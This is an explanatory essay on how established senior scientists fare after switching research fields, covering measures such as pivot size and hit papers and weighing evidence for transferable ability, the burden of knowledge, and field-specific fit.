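# How well established senior scientists perform after switching into a new field

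## What it means for a senior scientist to switch fields, and how the results are measured

Scientists sometimes leave the field in which they made their name for another. Physicists moved into molecular biology when it was young, and theoretical computer scientists have moved into economics. How well such people do matters to universities, funders, and anyone trying to recruit eminent researchers to a new problem. Some people expect outstanding ability to carry over to almost any subject, while others expect expertise not to transfer. Still others think the result depends on how well the newcomer's methods suit the field.

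The French mathematician René Thom won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, for work in differential topology, the study of smooth shapes and the maps between them. Years later he developed catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of how gradual changes in conditions can produce sudden jumps. He is perhaps more famous for the later theory, according to The Week's *How winning awards can drag down productivity*. But fame is a loose measure of how well he performed after his move, and a better assessment requires deciding how far he moved, what counts as success, and whom to compare him with.

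### Who counts as a switcher

A *switcher* is a researcher who moves from the field where they earned their reputation (the *home field*) to another (the *target field*). An *insider* is a researcher who trained in the target field and works there.

An established senior scientist is someone with a long research record and a reputation built on it. Publication databases don't record reputation, so researchers use proxies. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) studied American mathematicians before and after Soviet colleagues arrived in the early 1990s. They treated mathematicians as probably tenured if at least ten years had passed since their first paper, reasoning that postdoctoral posts in mathematics were rare at the time, so anyone still publishing after a decade likely had a permanent job. Their proxy for ability was papers per year before 1992, with 1.5 a year at the 90th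 percentile and 3.5 at the 99th. Both proxies are rough, since a mathematician may have tenure without being well known, or be celebrated despite publishing little. Prizes identify eminence more directly, but only for a handful of people.

It can be hard to tell when a scientist has switched fields. Borjas and Doran call a researcher's move from one set of research questions to another *cognitive mobility*, and note that a professor can make such a move while keeping the same post, title, colleagues and pay. Job histories miss many of these switches, so most studies look for them in publications.

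The smallest kind of move is a single paper on a new topic. *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, by Hill, Yin and colleagues, counts anyone who published at least one paper on COVID-19 in 2020 as a COVID-19 author, whatever else that person was working on. FQxI's *Risky Business* gives Erwin Schrödinger as an example of a scientist who changed direction. He wrote a famous short book on biology but remained a physicist.

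A lasting move within a discipline takes more, because the researcher has to keep producing work on the new topic, but they keep much of their old training and often stay in the same department. Zeng, Shen and colleagues looked for moves on this scale in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018), which covers 3,420 scientists who had each published at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They linked two papers by the same person if the papers shared a reference, used an algorithm to find clusters in the network, and treated each cluster of more than two papers as a topic. Their *switching probability* is the chance that a scientist's next paper falls in a different cluster from the last one. A physicist who alternates between two familiar topics for thirty years therefore scores high without entering a new field.

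A move between disciplines, such as from physics to biology, usually requires learning new facts, methods and standards of evidence. This is the kind of switch most people have in mind, but it is also the rarest, so large studies tend to rely on evidence from smaller moves. A scientist's first paper on an unfamiliar topic is weak evidence of how well they would perform ten years after changing disciplines.

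### Pivot size

Hill and colleagues treat switching fields as a matter of degree. They give each paper a *pivot size*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much its references differ from those in its author's earlier work.

1. Take the new paper and count how many of its references go to each journal. The counts form a list of numbers, or vector; call it **a**.
2. Take the papers that the same author published in the previous three years and count their references by journal in the same way. Call this vector **b**.
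3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. To do so, multiply the two counts for each journal, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors multiplied together. (The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)
4. Subtract the cosine from 1.

In symbols:

pivot size = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Suppose a topologist has cited only two journals in the past three years and now writes a paper that draws either slightly or mainly on biology. The counts below are invented.

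| References to | Topology journal | General mathematics journal | Biology journal | Length of vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past three years | 40 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| New paper, near move | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| New paper, far move | 5 | 0 | 12 | 13 |

For the near move, the products add up to 40 × 4 + 30 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 280. Dividing by 50 × 6 = 300 gives a cosine of 0.93, so the pivot size is 0.07. For the far move, the sum is 40 × 5 + 30 × 0 + 0 × 12 = 200, the cosine is 200 / (50 × 13) = 0.31, and the pivot size is 0.69. The pivot size would be 1 for a paper that cited only the biology journal, and 0 for a paper that cited only the two mathematics journals in the old four-to-three proportion, however many references it had.

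A pivot size of 0.5, in the middle of the scale, does not indicate that a scientist has switched fields, because scientists' choice of journals shifts even during ordinary research. Hill and colleagues compared pivot size with changes in the field codes that a bibliographic database assigns to papers, using a scheme of 22 broad fields. The average pivot size was about 0.7 when an author entered a new broad field and about 0.5 when the author did not.

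The drawback of using journals is that the formula treats any two as wholly unrelated. A topologist who stops citing one topology journal and starts citing a very similar one appears to have switched fields. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the study for an organisation that publishes evaluations of research, lists the choice of journals over fields as one of several concerns. Hill and colleagues defend the choice because the 40,225 journals in their data give a finer scale than 154 narrow fields, and because the quality of field codes is disputed. When they ran the calculation with field codes, the scores were so compressed that only 5 percent of papers had a pivot size above 0.5. Databases also list each year's computer science conference proceedings as a separate journal, so a computer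 scientist who cites the same conference every year can appear to switch fields repeatedly.

The three-year window matters more for studying senior switchers. When a physicist moves to biology, her first biology papers will have large pivot sizes. Once she has published only biology for three years, her next biology paper will count as a small pivot. Pivot size therefore captures only the period just after a move, and researchers who settle successfully stop being counted as movers. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis using all of an author's earlier papers, which lessens the problem but does not remove it, since the new work gradually becomes part of the record.

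Borjas and Doran measured the distance between the American Mathematical Society's 73 fields of mathematics by how often papers in one field cite papers in another. A distance of 0 means staying in the same field, and 1 means moving to the field that the home field cites least. The median distance between two different fields was 0.99, so by this measure a move within mathematics is usually a long one. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of applicants to doctoral programmes, used three measures: whether applicants changed discipline, a distance based on how often applicants from one field apply to another, and a distance based on language.

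### What to count as success

The simplest measure is papers per year, but it ranks ten minor papers above one that changes a field. Zeng and colleagues used both papers per year and the average number of citations a scientist's papers received within ten years of publication, and found the two almost uncorrelated among the physicists they studied. A scientist who switches fields can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a claim that switchers become "less productive" should specify which measure it uses.

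Raw citation counts are misleading when a scientist changes fields, because papers in some fields are cited far more than papers in others. A mathematician who moves into medicine may collect more citations for work of no greater merit. The usual remedy is to divide a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year, so that a score of 1 is average. This requires assigning each paper to the right field, which is hardest for papers that straddle two. A few very highly cited papers can also dominate an average.

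A *hit paper* is one of the 5 percent most cited papers in its field and year. Hill and colleagues chose this as their main outcome because progress may depend on a small number of important papers. They used it to find their best-known result, the *pivot penalty*, which is the fall in a paper's impact as its pivot size grows. But a paper that just misses the cut-off counts the same as one that nobody cites, and many researchers never write a hit paper, so the hit rate is of little use for judging a single career.

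Switching fields also takes time. Borjas and Doran define a *preparation spell* as the time between two consecutive papers by the same researcher, and they use it to estimate how long a newcomer needs to learn the new material and publish a paper. Someone who tries a new field and gives up may never publish the next paper, so the failed attempt leaves no completed spell to measure. Switchers can also hide the time they spend learning the new field by publishing leftover work from their old one in the meantime.

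Hill and colleagues also checked whether later patents cite a paper, a sign that someone outside academic science has used it. Patent citation rates also vary by field and are far higher for nanotechnology papers than for astrophysics papers, so comparisons need to account for field.

Except for some preprint studies, all these measures start from published papers, so they leave out unpublished work. To capture some of that work, Hill and colleagues checked which of 1.07 million preprints, papers posted online before a journal accepts them, were later published. This method still misses projects that a newcomer drops before writing anything down.

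### Four standards of comparison

We can judge a scientist's performance from any of these measures only by comparing the result with something else. Suppose one in four of a mathematician's papers in her home field were hit papers, and after she moves to biology, one in ten are.

One way to measure how scientists perform after switching fields is to compare their later work with their own earlier work. *Become a better you* (2021) compares the average citations of an author's late papers with those of the same author's early papers, and expresses the difference as a share of the early average. This controls for differences in talent, because the same person wrote both sets of papers. However, the standard is harsh for eminent scientists. They became eminent because of an exceptional run of work, and such runs tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whether or not the scientist changes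 field.

The same mathematician has done well compared with the average biologist. By definition, about one biology paper in twenty is a hit, and her rate is twice that. This comparison would matter to a department choosing between her and a typical biologist, but it is little help in judging whether moving was a good use of her talents, because a person of her ability might have beaten the average in almost any field.

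The third standard is how well similar scientists did who stayed in the home field. If comparable mathematicians who stayed fell from one hit in four to one in eight over the same years, most of her decline would have happened anyway. Comparable people are hard to find. For one analysis, Hill and colleagues took 6,406 scientists who had first published in 2005 and had written on COVID-19 in 2020. They paired each with a scientist who had the same starting year and main field, had written no COVID-19 paper, and had as similar an output as possible from 2015 to 2019.

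Such matching cannot account for why one of the two scientists moved. In Borjas and Doran's model, a mathematician changes field only when the expected gain outweighs the effort of learning new skills and finding new collaborators. Some switchers will therefore have unusually good prospects in the new field, while others will be leaving a field that has stagnated. Both groups differ from the scientists who stay. Researchers try to avoid this problem by studying events that push only some scientists to move, such as the Soviet influx or the retraction of a paper on which others had been building.

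The last standard is how much the target field gained. Our mathematician might publish little in biology but supply a method that hundreds of biologists adopt. She would then have fallen short of her own past record but helped biology greatly. People often have this kind of contribution in mind when they praise a famous switcher, and it is the hardest of the four standards to measure. Citations to her own papers capture only part of it. To measure it fully, we would also need to know whether a biologist would soon have found the same method, and what mathematics lost when she left. The Unjournal's evaluator lists "under-explored benefits of pivoting" among the concerns about the pivot study.

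### Career age and age since birth

*Career age* is the number of years since a researcher's first publication. Large studies use it because it can be calculated from publication records, which seldom include dates of birth. It can differ widely among researchers of the same age. At 45, a researcher who first published at 23 has a career age of 22, while one who first published at 38 has a career age of 7.

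Changes in memory and reasoning speed track years since birth, while permanent posts, reputation, students and administrative duties more closely track years in the profession. A 55-year-old switcher may have a career age of 30 and a senior scientist's obligations, but no experience in the target field. If switchers with a high career age do worse than those with a low one, that result alone does not show whether they learn more slowly or have less time to learn.

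## The case that outstanding scientists do well in any field they enter

People who expect eminent scientists to succeed in a new field often point to Max Delbrück, Francis Crick and John Hopfield, who started in physics and did celebrated work in biology. They argue that even insiders don't know the answers to open research problems, and that a newcomer can learn the background in a few years or ask a colleague. It is much harder to acquire the judgement to choose a good problem, simplify it and notice when an argument has gone wrong, and an outstanding scientist already has that. Supporters add that a newcomer hasn't absorbed the new field's habits of thought and knows methods that insiders never learned.

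### Ability as the scarce input

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that papers, funding and citations are spread extremely unevenly among scientists, and cites earlier work suggesting that only a tiny minority of scientists advance science through what they publish. If so, a field that attracts one of them may gain more than it would from dozens of ordinary recruits.

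The biologist Eve Marder (2015), in *Lost voices*, compares scientists who die young with singers such as Janis Joplin, who would have gone on to write songs that nobody else could. The memoir *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022* takes nearly the opposite view. Its author finds it hard to believe that other investigators would have needed more than a year or two to find the double helix if Watson and Crick had not. On this view, exceptional people mostly make discoveries happen sooner, which may still be very valuable to a field that needs results quickly.

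Unequal output could also arise if a few people were each exceptionally good at one subject, or if early success brought money and students that made later success easier, so it does not show that the ability behind it is general. The 452 eminent life scientists that Azoulay and colleagues' study focused on had received an average of about $16.6 million each from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so their records probably reflect resources as well as talent. Experiments on the transfer of problem-solving skill test more directly whether ability is general.

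### Freedom from the field's habits

Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* argues that outsiders are readier to replace a theory because they have less invested in it, while insiders are often better at working it out in detail but grow attached to it. The microbiologist Ludwik Fleck, quoted in *Science and prizes*, thought that a complete system of opinions "offers enduring resistance to anything that contradicts it". Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, borrow the phrase "focused naïveté" from the sociologists Gieryn and Hirsh for the outsider's useful ignorance of what everyone else assumes.

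They also tell the story of the longitude prize. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock. The story supports the value of outsiders, but it fits poorly with a belief in all-purpose genius, because Newton, the greatest scientist involved, wrongly ruled out other methods.

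Insiders may be less stubborn than this argument assumes. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier tests gave little support to the claim that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices. They suspect that leading figures have more influence over ordinary research, where no single result is decisive enough to change everyone's mind.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper that one of these stars had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, an algorithm found other papers on similar subjects, and each resulting group counted as a subfield. The study compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

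After a death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, and the increase was concentrated among highly cited work:

| Citation rank among biomedical papers of the same year | Change in papers by scientists who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
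| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The changes in the lower three quarters are too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics, but the growth came only from papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier literature. This fits the idea that newcomers approach familiar problems differently.

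The stars seem to have discouraged newcomers without blocking them. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels and another three edited journals. Yet contributions from outsiders rose by about 13 percent after the death of a star in the more cited half of the group, compared with 4 percent for the rest.

But many of the newcomers had probably done similar work before. The median subfield contained 58 papers when its star died, so a biologist could count as an outsider after years of work on a closely related question. Azoulay and colleagues could trace an author's background only if the author had an NIH grant or a post at a US medical school. The outsiders they identified were therefore already part of academic biomedicine and had much less to learn than a mathematician entering biology would.

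The newcomers' total output did not rise either, because their papers in the star's old subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. They also arrived after the star had gone, whereas a scientist who switches fields usually enters while the new field's leaders are still in place.

### Methods that insiders lack

A problem can be hard in one representation and easy in another. Jeppesen and Lakhani illustrate this with an example from the social scientist Scott Page. A circle of radius 5 around the origin is x² + y² = 25 in ordinary x and y coordinates, but r = 5 in polar coordinates, which locate a point by its distance r from the origin and an angle. A rectangle is easier to describe in x and y coordinates. Even a clever person who knows only one system will struggle with problems that suit the other.

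Jeppesen and Lakhani looked for this effect on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to research problems. Anyone can register, and the companies judge entries without knowing who sent them. The study covers 166 problems from 26 firms, posted to a community that grew to more than 80,000 people. Of these, 993 submitted solutions, and the firms declared 49 problems solved. In one case, a company's toxicologists could not explain the significance of a pathology they had observed. A protein crystallographer, who would not normally have come across such a problem, solved it with methods common in her field.

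The evidence on distance comes from a survey of people who had submitted solutions, with 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their expertise on a scale from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). Jeppesen and Lakhani estimated that the odds of winning rose by 3.3 percent with each step away from the solver's own field, after adjusting for the hours each person had worked and for the choice to enter at all.

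The effect is small and uncertain. When Jeppesen and Lakhani dropped the 36 respondents who had worked in teams, the probability of a link this strong arising by chance rose from about 5 to 11 percent. The average distance rating was only 2.9, so most entrants were working on problems inside or near their own fields. People who thought a problem was too far from anything they knew could ignore it. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that the advantage might reverse at greater distances.

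The winners tended to list fewer scientific interests than the losers, which suggests that they were specialists rather than people who could excel in any field. Nearly three-quarters said their entries drew partly or wholly on solutions that they or others had already developed, so their advantage seems to have been knowing a method that happened to fit the problem.

The contests also favoured outsiders in ways that ordinary research does not. The companies' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of the problems, so the sample leaves out the many problems that insiders solve without help. The companies had also defined each problem, explaining in two or three pages what they needed and how they would judge success. A senior scientist entering a new field usually has to work out which problems matter, and a lack of background may hurt most at that stage.

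Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, looked for a similar advantage in published research. They built a model from 19.9 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents to estimate how likely any combination of topics or cited journals was. The model infers subject areas from past papers and gives each journal a weight in each area, with each journal's weights adding up to 1. To measure how well a group of journals fits together, it multiplies their weights within each area and adds up the products.

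Suppose there are only two areas, biology and physics. Two biology journals with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Pairing the first with a physics journal weighted (0.1, 0.9) lowers the score to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Lower scores mean more surprising combinations. The full model also accounts for each journal's popularity, but *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026), which uses the same kind of measure, leaves popularity out of the surprise score because two obscure but closely related journals would otherwise look like a surprising pair.

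Shi and Evans then measured the average distance between authors' publishing backgrounds and the journal where their new paper appeared. They call a paper an *expedition* when its authors publish for an audience far from their own discipline. About 35 percent of the most surprising biomedical expeditions were in the top 10 percent by citations for their year, 3.5 times the rate for a random paper. Authors with unusually varied careers and teams with unusual mixtures of backgrounds also did better, but the relationship was weaker.

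Supporters of eminent switchers have in mind something close to an expedition, in which scientists bring an unfamiliar approach to a problem that their new audience already cares about. Imported tools can be especially valuable. Shi and Evans mention a computer system for searching protein and DNA databases, described in one of the 15 most cited papers of all time. That paper ranked in the 97th percentile for how unusual its mix of cited journals was, but only in the 15th for how unusual its mix of topics was.

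This result may be compatible with the pivot penalty, Hill and colleagues' finding that impact falls as pivot size grows. A physicist who publishes in a biology journal while still citing her usual physics literature has made a long expedition but a small pivot, and she may be benefiting from what she already knows rather than starting again.

Shi and Evans studied only papers that had passed peer review, so they had no record of the expeditions that failed. They expect the link between expeditions and impact to depend on how sceptical reviewers are of novel work. If reviewers are harder on unfamiliar scientists from other fields, the papers that get through will be unusually good even if most attempts fail. Shi and Evans do not claim that expeditions cause higher impact, and they found no significant link between expeditions and highly cited patents. They also found that Nobel prizewinning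 papers combined unusual topics but drew on a less surprising mix of journals than average.

Earlier research on interdisciplinary work gave conflicting results. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* describes a study of Dutch physics programmes by Rinia, van Leeuwen and van Raan. Programmes that published more outside physics had lower impact in raw citations than those at the core of the discipline, but the gap narrowed when the researchers used relative measures of impact.

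*The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) offers a reason why newcomers to a field might help in some cases and not others. Many discoveries need one person who knows the field well enough to recognise an anomaly, and another who knows a pattern from elsewhere that would explain it. An eminent newcomer may have the explanation without knowing that anyone needs it, and however able she is, she would then depend on insiders to show her the anomaly.

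### What the view predicts for a senior switcher

If outstanding ability carries over to any field, an outstanding senior scientist who switches fields should outperform the average insider after some time learning the basics. She should also do about as well as equally able colleagues who stayed in her original field. Among switchers, those with the best records before moving should have the best records afterwards, even when the new field is distant from the old one. Testing this requires comparing eminent newcomers with ordinary ones, whereas the research on InnoCentive, expeditions and star deaths mainly compares outsiders with insiders, or work far from a researcher's own field with work closer to it.

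How long a switcher's advantage lasts should help show where it comes from. A switcher who succeeds through general ability should still be ahead ten years after the move. If she succeeds because she doesn't share the field's assumptions, her best papers should come early, before she absorbs them. If her advantage comes from methods she brought with her, it should last until insiders learn them and appear only in fields where the methods are useful.

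## The case that expertise stays in the field where it was earned

Eminent scientists may do poorly in a new field despite their ability. On this view, ability produces results only when combined with knowledge that takes decades to acquire, and most of that knowledge is of little use in other fields.

A mathematician who moves into biology leaves behind judgment and contacts as well as facts. In mathematics, she knows her techniques well enough to sense when one is about to fail. She knows which problems are worth attempting, partly because she has watched colleagues spend years on others and publish nothing. She also has colleagues who can tell her within a day that an idea is wrong. In biology, she might spend a year on a problem that biologists gave up on long ago, because she doesn't know whom to ask.

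A senior scientist who switches fields can learn the new field's facts by reading, but judgement is harder to regain. If judgement comes mostly from experience of particular cases, as this view holds, she has to build it up again.

Some techniques can also be known to very few people. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) gives the example of the microprocessor in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the history that Jones quotes, an engineer named Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

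### The burden of knowledge

Albert Einstein complained in 1932 that science kept growing while "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". Jones turned this complaint into an economic model of the *burden of knowledge*, his term for the growing amount that a researcher must learn before adding to a field.

1. Each area of application, such as aircraft or drugs, rests on a body of foundational knowledge. Jones pictures it as a circle and calls the total amount of knowledge its depth, *D*. Depth grows as technology advances.
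2. An innovator chooses what fraction of the circle to learn. This is her breadth, *b*. She learns an amount *b* × *D*, at a cost of (*b* × *D*)^ε, where ε is a positive number.
3. Broader knowledge gives her more ideas, in proportion to *b*^β. Jones assumes that β is smaller than ε, so beyond some point extra breadth costs more than it brings in.
4. At the best choice of breadth, learning 1 percent more raises her lifetime income from ideas by β percent and her costs by ε percent, and the two amounts are equal. She therefore spends a fixed share of that income, β/ε, on education. As the economy grows, ideas earn more and each generation trains more.
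5. If depth grows fast enough, the extra training doesn't keep up, and each generation covers a smaller fraction of the circle.
6. Putting an idea into practice takes knowledge from the whole circle, so the smallest possible team has 1/*b* members, rounded up.

Suppose that ε is 1 and that one generation faces a depth of 20 units. Its members learn 10 units each, cover half the circle and work in pairs. The next generation faces a depth of 36 and learns 12 units each. Its members have trained longer than their predecessors, but they cover only a third of the circle and need teams of three. (These numbers are invented.)

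Jones's innovators choose a field once, at the start of their careers, so the model has no switchers. But it implies that anyone who did start again would need a second education. That education would be larger in each generation, because insiders' training keeps growing. It would also be larger in a deeper field, if the switcher learned the same share of it. In the example, learning a third of a field with a depth of 36 takes 12 units of education, while learning a third of one with a depth of 12 takes only 4. An older switcher would have fewer years left in which to make the extra education worthwhile.

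The prediction about deep fields applies mainly to newcomers who want a broad view. In the model, people avoid overcrowded areas, which evens out incomes across fields. As a result, insiders in deep fields get no more education than insiders in shallow ones, but they know a narrower slice of their field. A newcomer who is content with one slice therefore needs to learn about as much in either field, while one who wants a broad view has more to learn in a deep field. The second group probably includes most senior scientists, who are used to choosing the problems and directing the work. The model also treats areas as separate, so it overstates how much a scientist has to learn when the new field shares foundations with the old one.

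### Evidence from patents

Jones tested these ideas on 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. He found birth dates for 56,281 inventors by matching their names and postcodes to a website of public birth records. He treated an inventor's age at first patent as a sign of when their education ended. He measured specialisation among people who patented alone by calculating how often their next patent fell in a different one of 414 technological classes.

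| Measure | Period | Average | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | 1975–99 | 2.03 | +0.29 (14%) |
| Age at first patent, among people who first patented between 25 and 35 | 1985–99 | 31.0 years | +0.66 years (2%) |
| Chance that a solo inventor's next patent is in a different class | 1975–93 | 53.5% | −3.4 percentage points (6%) |

Team size rose in all 36 broader categories that Jones examined, and field switching fell in 34 of them. He argues that other explanations do not easily account for the whole pattern. If the amount to learn had stayed the same, inventors who trained for longer should have become broader, but they became narrower.

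Jones also compared shallow and deep areas. He measured a patent's depth by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents that those cited, and so on. Teams were larger in deeper areas. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors and patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41, yet inventors in both categories first patented at about the same age, 29.9 and 29.5. This fits his model, in which people respond to depth by specialising rather than by training longer.

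The evidence on switching is weaker. A one-standard-deviation increase in the size of the tree lowered the chance of changing class by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, from an average of more than 50 percent. Jones measured the depth of the patent the inventor was moving on from, so this result suggests that people are slightly less likely to leave deep areas, but it doesn't measure how hard those areas are to enter.

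Inventors were also more likely to have changed class when more time had passed between two patents, by about 2 percentage points for each extra year. Jones notes that this would fit with inventors needing time to re-educate themselves. It would also happen if their interests drifted or their employers gave them new projects.

These figures measure how often inventors move, not how well they do afterwards. Many of the moves must also be small, because there are 414 classes. The sample of ages is weak too, because postcodes were available only for inventors who had not yet signed over their rights to a company or other institution when the patent was granted.

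### Evidence from scientists

Mathematical scientists have also become more specialized. In *The Specialization of Scientists*, Borjas and Doran divided mathematics and neighbouring theoretical subjects into 63 fields. Researchers who began publishing between 1945 and 1956 took an average of 18 years to publish in a third field, compared with about 30 years for those who began between 1969 and 1980. The later researchers published slightly more papers, so lower output can't explain the change.

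A larger profession also encourages people to specialise, but Borjas and Doran estimated that a fivefold increase in the number of scientists would reduce the average number of fields by only 0.14. The average actually fell from about 3.8 fields over a 30-year career to 2.9, and they consider the burden of knowledge a likely contributor. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) studied 48,851 researchers who had published in leading mathematics journals and found that the age at first publication in those journals, the number of references in single-author papers, and the number of co-authors all rose over 64 years. Jones (2010) reports in *Age and Great Invention* that notable inventions and ideas also came at later ages over the past century.

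Long-term trends have many possible causes, so a sudden increase in knowledge makes a better test. The collapse of the Soviet Union caused one by bringing a large body of unfamiliar mathematics to the West. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found that research teams then grew most in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest. An earlier version of the study, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), found that researchers in those subfields also became more specialised. This is good evidence that new knowledge changes how insiders work, but not that it makes a field harder for newcomers.

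Specialisation in the first ten years of a mathematician's career stopped increasing around 1990, although Borjas and Doran saw no sign that the burden had become lighter. They attribute this to teamwork, because papers with more authors were more likely to take a researcher into a new field. The burden may therefore matter less to a switcher who can rely on collaborators.

The evidence doesn't support the idea that specialists have an advantage in everything they do. Risha, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, called scientists generalists if no field accounted for half of their papers. The share of generalists fell from about 55 percent in the 1960s to 40 percent in the 2010s. Yet among interdisciplinary teams, the odds of producing a highly *disruptive* paper were 31 percent higher for teams of generalists than for teams of specialists. A disruptive paper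 is one that later work tends to cite without citing the paper's own sources. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) links disruption to teams with many first-time authors, who have even less expertise.

Neither first-time authors nor generalists closely resemble a senior scientist who switches fields. A first-time author has no earlier expertise to lose, and a generalist may have worked across several fields from the start. Risha and colleagues tracked scientists with ten or more papers and found that 82 percent consistently remained either specialists or generalists. A topologist who moves to biology at 55 after a career in topology is still a specialist, but she now works outside her speciality.

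### The cost of the work left undone

When a scientist switches fields, her original field loses the work she would have done there. This loss is largest for the most productive scientists, who are also the ones other fields most want to recruit.

Suppose a mathematician publishes two good papers a year. She moves to biology, spends three years retraining without publishing, and then publishes 1.5 good papers a year until she retires. An average biologist in this example publishes 0.5 a year. All the figures are invented.

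| Working years left | Papers if she stays | Papers if she moves | Papers a year she would need in biology to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 30 | 18 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 60 | 40.5 | 2.2 |

In a hypothetical case, a mathematician moves into biology with 15 years left in her career. She publishes 18 papers there, while the average biologist publishes 7.5 in the same period. But this is 12 fewer than the 30 she would have published in mathematics. She loses half of those 12 to retraining and half to lower output afterwards. If the biology literature were deeper and she needed six years to retrain, she would publish only 13.5 papers there.

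With three years of retraining and 15 years left, the move could still be worthwhile if each of her biology papers were worth at least about 1.7 times as much as one of her mathematics papers. It would also be worthwhile if her output in mathematics was about to fall. If she could expect to write only one good mathematics paper a year, she would write 15 papers by staying and 18 by moving. What she gives up by moving therefore depends on what she would have done next, and her past record is a poor guide to that.

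Mathematics may not lose everything she would have written, either. Jones assumes that researchers working on the same subject partly duplicate one another. If so, colleagues would eventually publish some of her results, and mathematics would lose less if she left a crowded subfield than if she left one where she worked almost alone.

Scientists seem reluctant to change direction without a lot of extra money. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how researchers responded when the NIH offered money for particular topics, and found that even a small change of topic required substantial funding. An earlier draft estimated that a one-standard-deviation change, which Myers considered qualitatively small, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). These sums measure reluctance to move,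 which could reflect the difficulty of learning, the value of the abandoned work or a preference for familiar topics. Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

Funders rarely pay for retraining directly. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Most grants pay for research, so a scientist who switches fields has to keep publishing while she learns.

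### Fields with little to learn

Even if all of this is true, the burden may be small in a field with little accumulated knowledge. Insiders there have had little time to build up an advantage, and a newcomer might reach the frontier in months. Jones himself suggests that a scientific revolution could lighten the burden by simplifying what people need to know.

The reply is valid within the model, but a field with a short literature can still take a lot of learning. Jones counts all the knowledge an area depends on. In his example, aircraft require fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. A new branch of aircraft design might have only fifty papers of its own and still take years to enter. Fields with less to learn also attract more people, and in the model people keep arriving until crowding cancels out the advantage. The best opportunities would then go to those who arrived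 first.

Researchers could test the reply by comparing scientists with similar records who made moves of similar size into fields of different depth. They could estimate each field's depth from citation trees, as Jones did for patents, and measure the time to first publication in the new field and the later share of hit papers. If the burden of knowledge holds switchers back, those who enter shallow fields should publish sooner and suffer a smaller pivot penalty, and those who enter a field early should do better than equally able people who enter after its literature has grown. If switchers do equally badly in shallow and deep fields, the cause is more likely to be the loss of colleagues or of a feel for good problems than the amount of reading.

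Bolder or better-informed scientists may favour young fields, so the best test would use an event, such as the closure of a large research programme, that pushed similar scientists in different directions, some towards young fields and others towards established ones.

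## The case that results depend on the field entered and the method brought to it

The same scientist might do very well in one new field and poorly in another. On this view, which draws on the sociology of science, switchers do well when the new field is young, its open problems suit a method they already know, and an institution gives them a place to work. The protein crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem on InnoCentive, for example, used a method she already knew.

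Sociologists have studied the origins of experimental psychology and radio astronomy, which are relevant to this view along with the moves into molecular biology and economics.

### Psychology and the shortage of chairs in physiology

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, asked why experimental psychology took off in Germany in the late nineteenth century, when people in several countries already had the necessary ideas. Books, reviews and theoretical works on the subject rose from 69 in the decade to 1876 to 246 in the decade to 1896. Ben-David and Collins argued that specialists can come before the growing burden of knowledge that is usually said to produce them. Once people could make a career as psychologists, they had a reason to develop the ideas and teach them to students.

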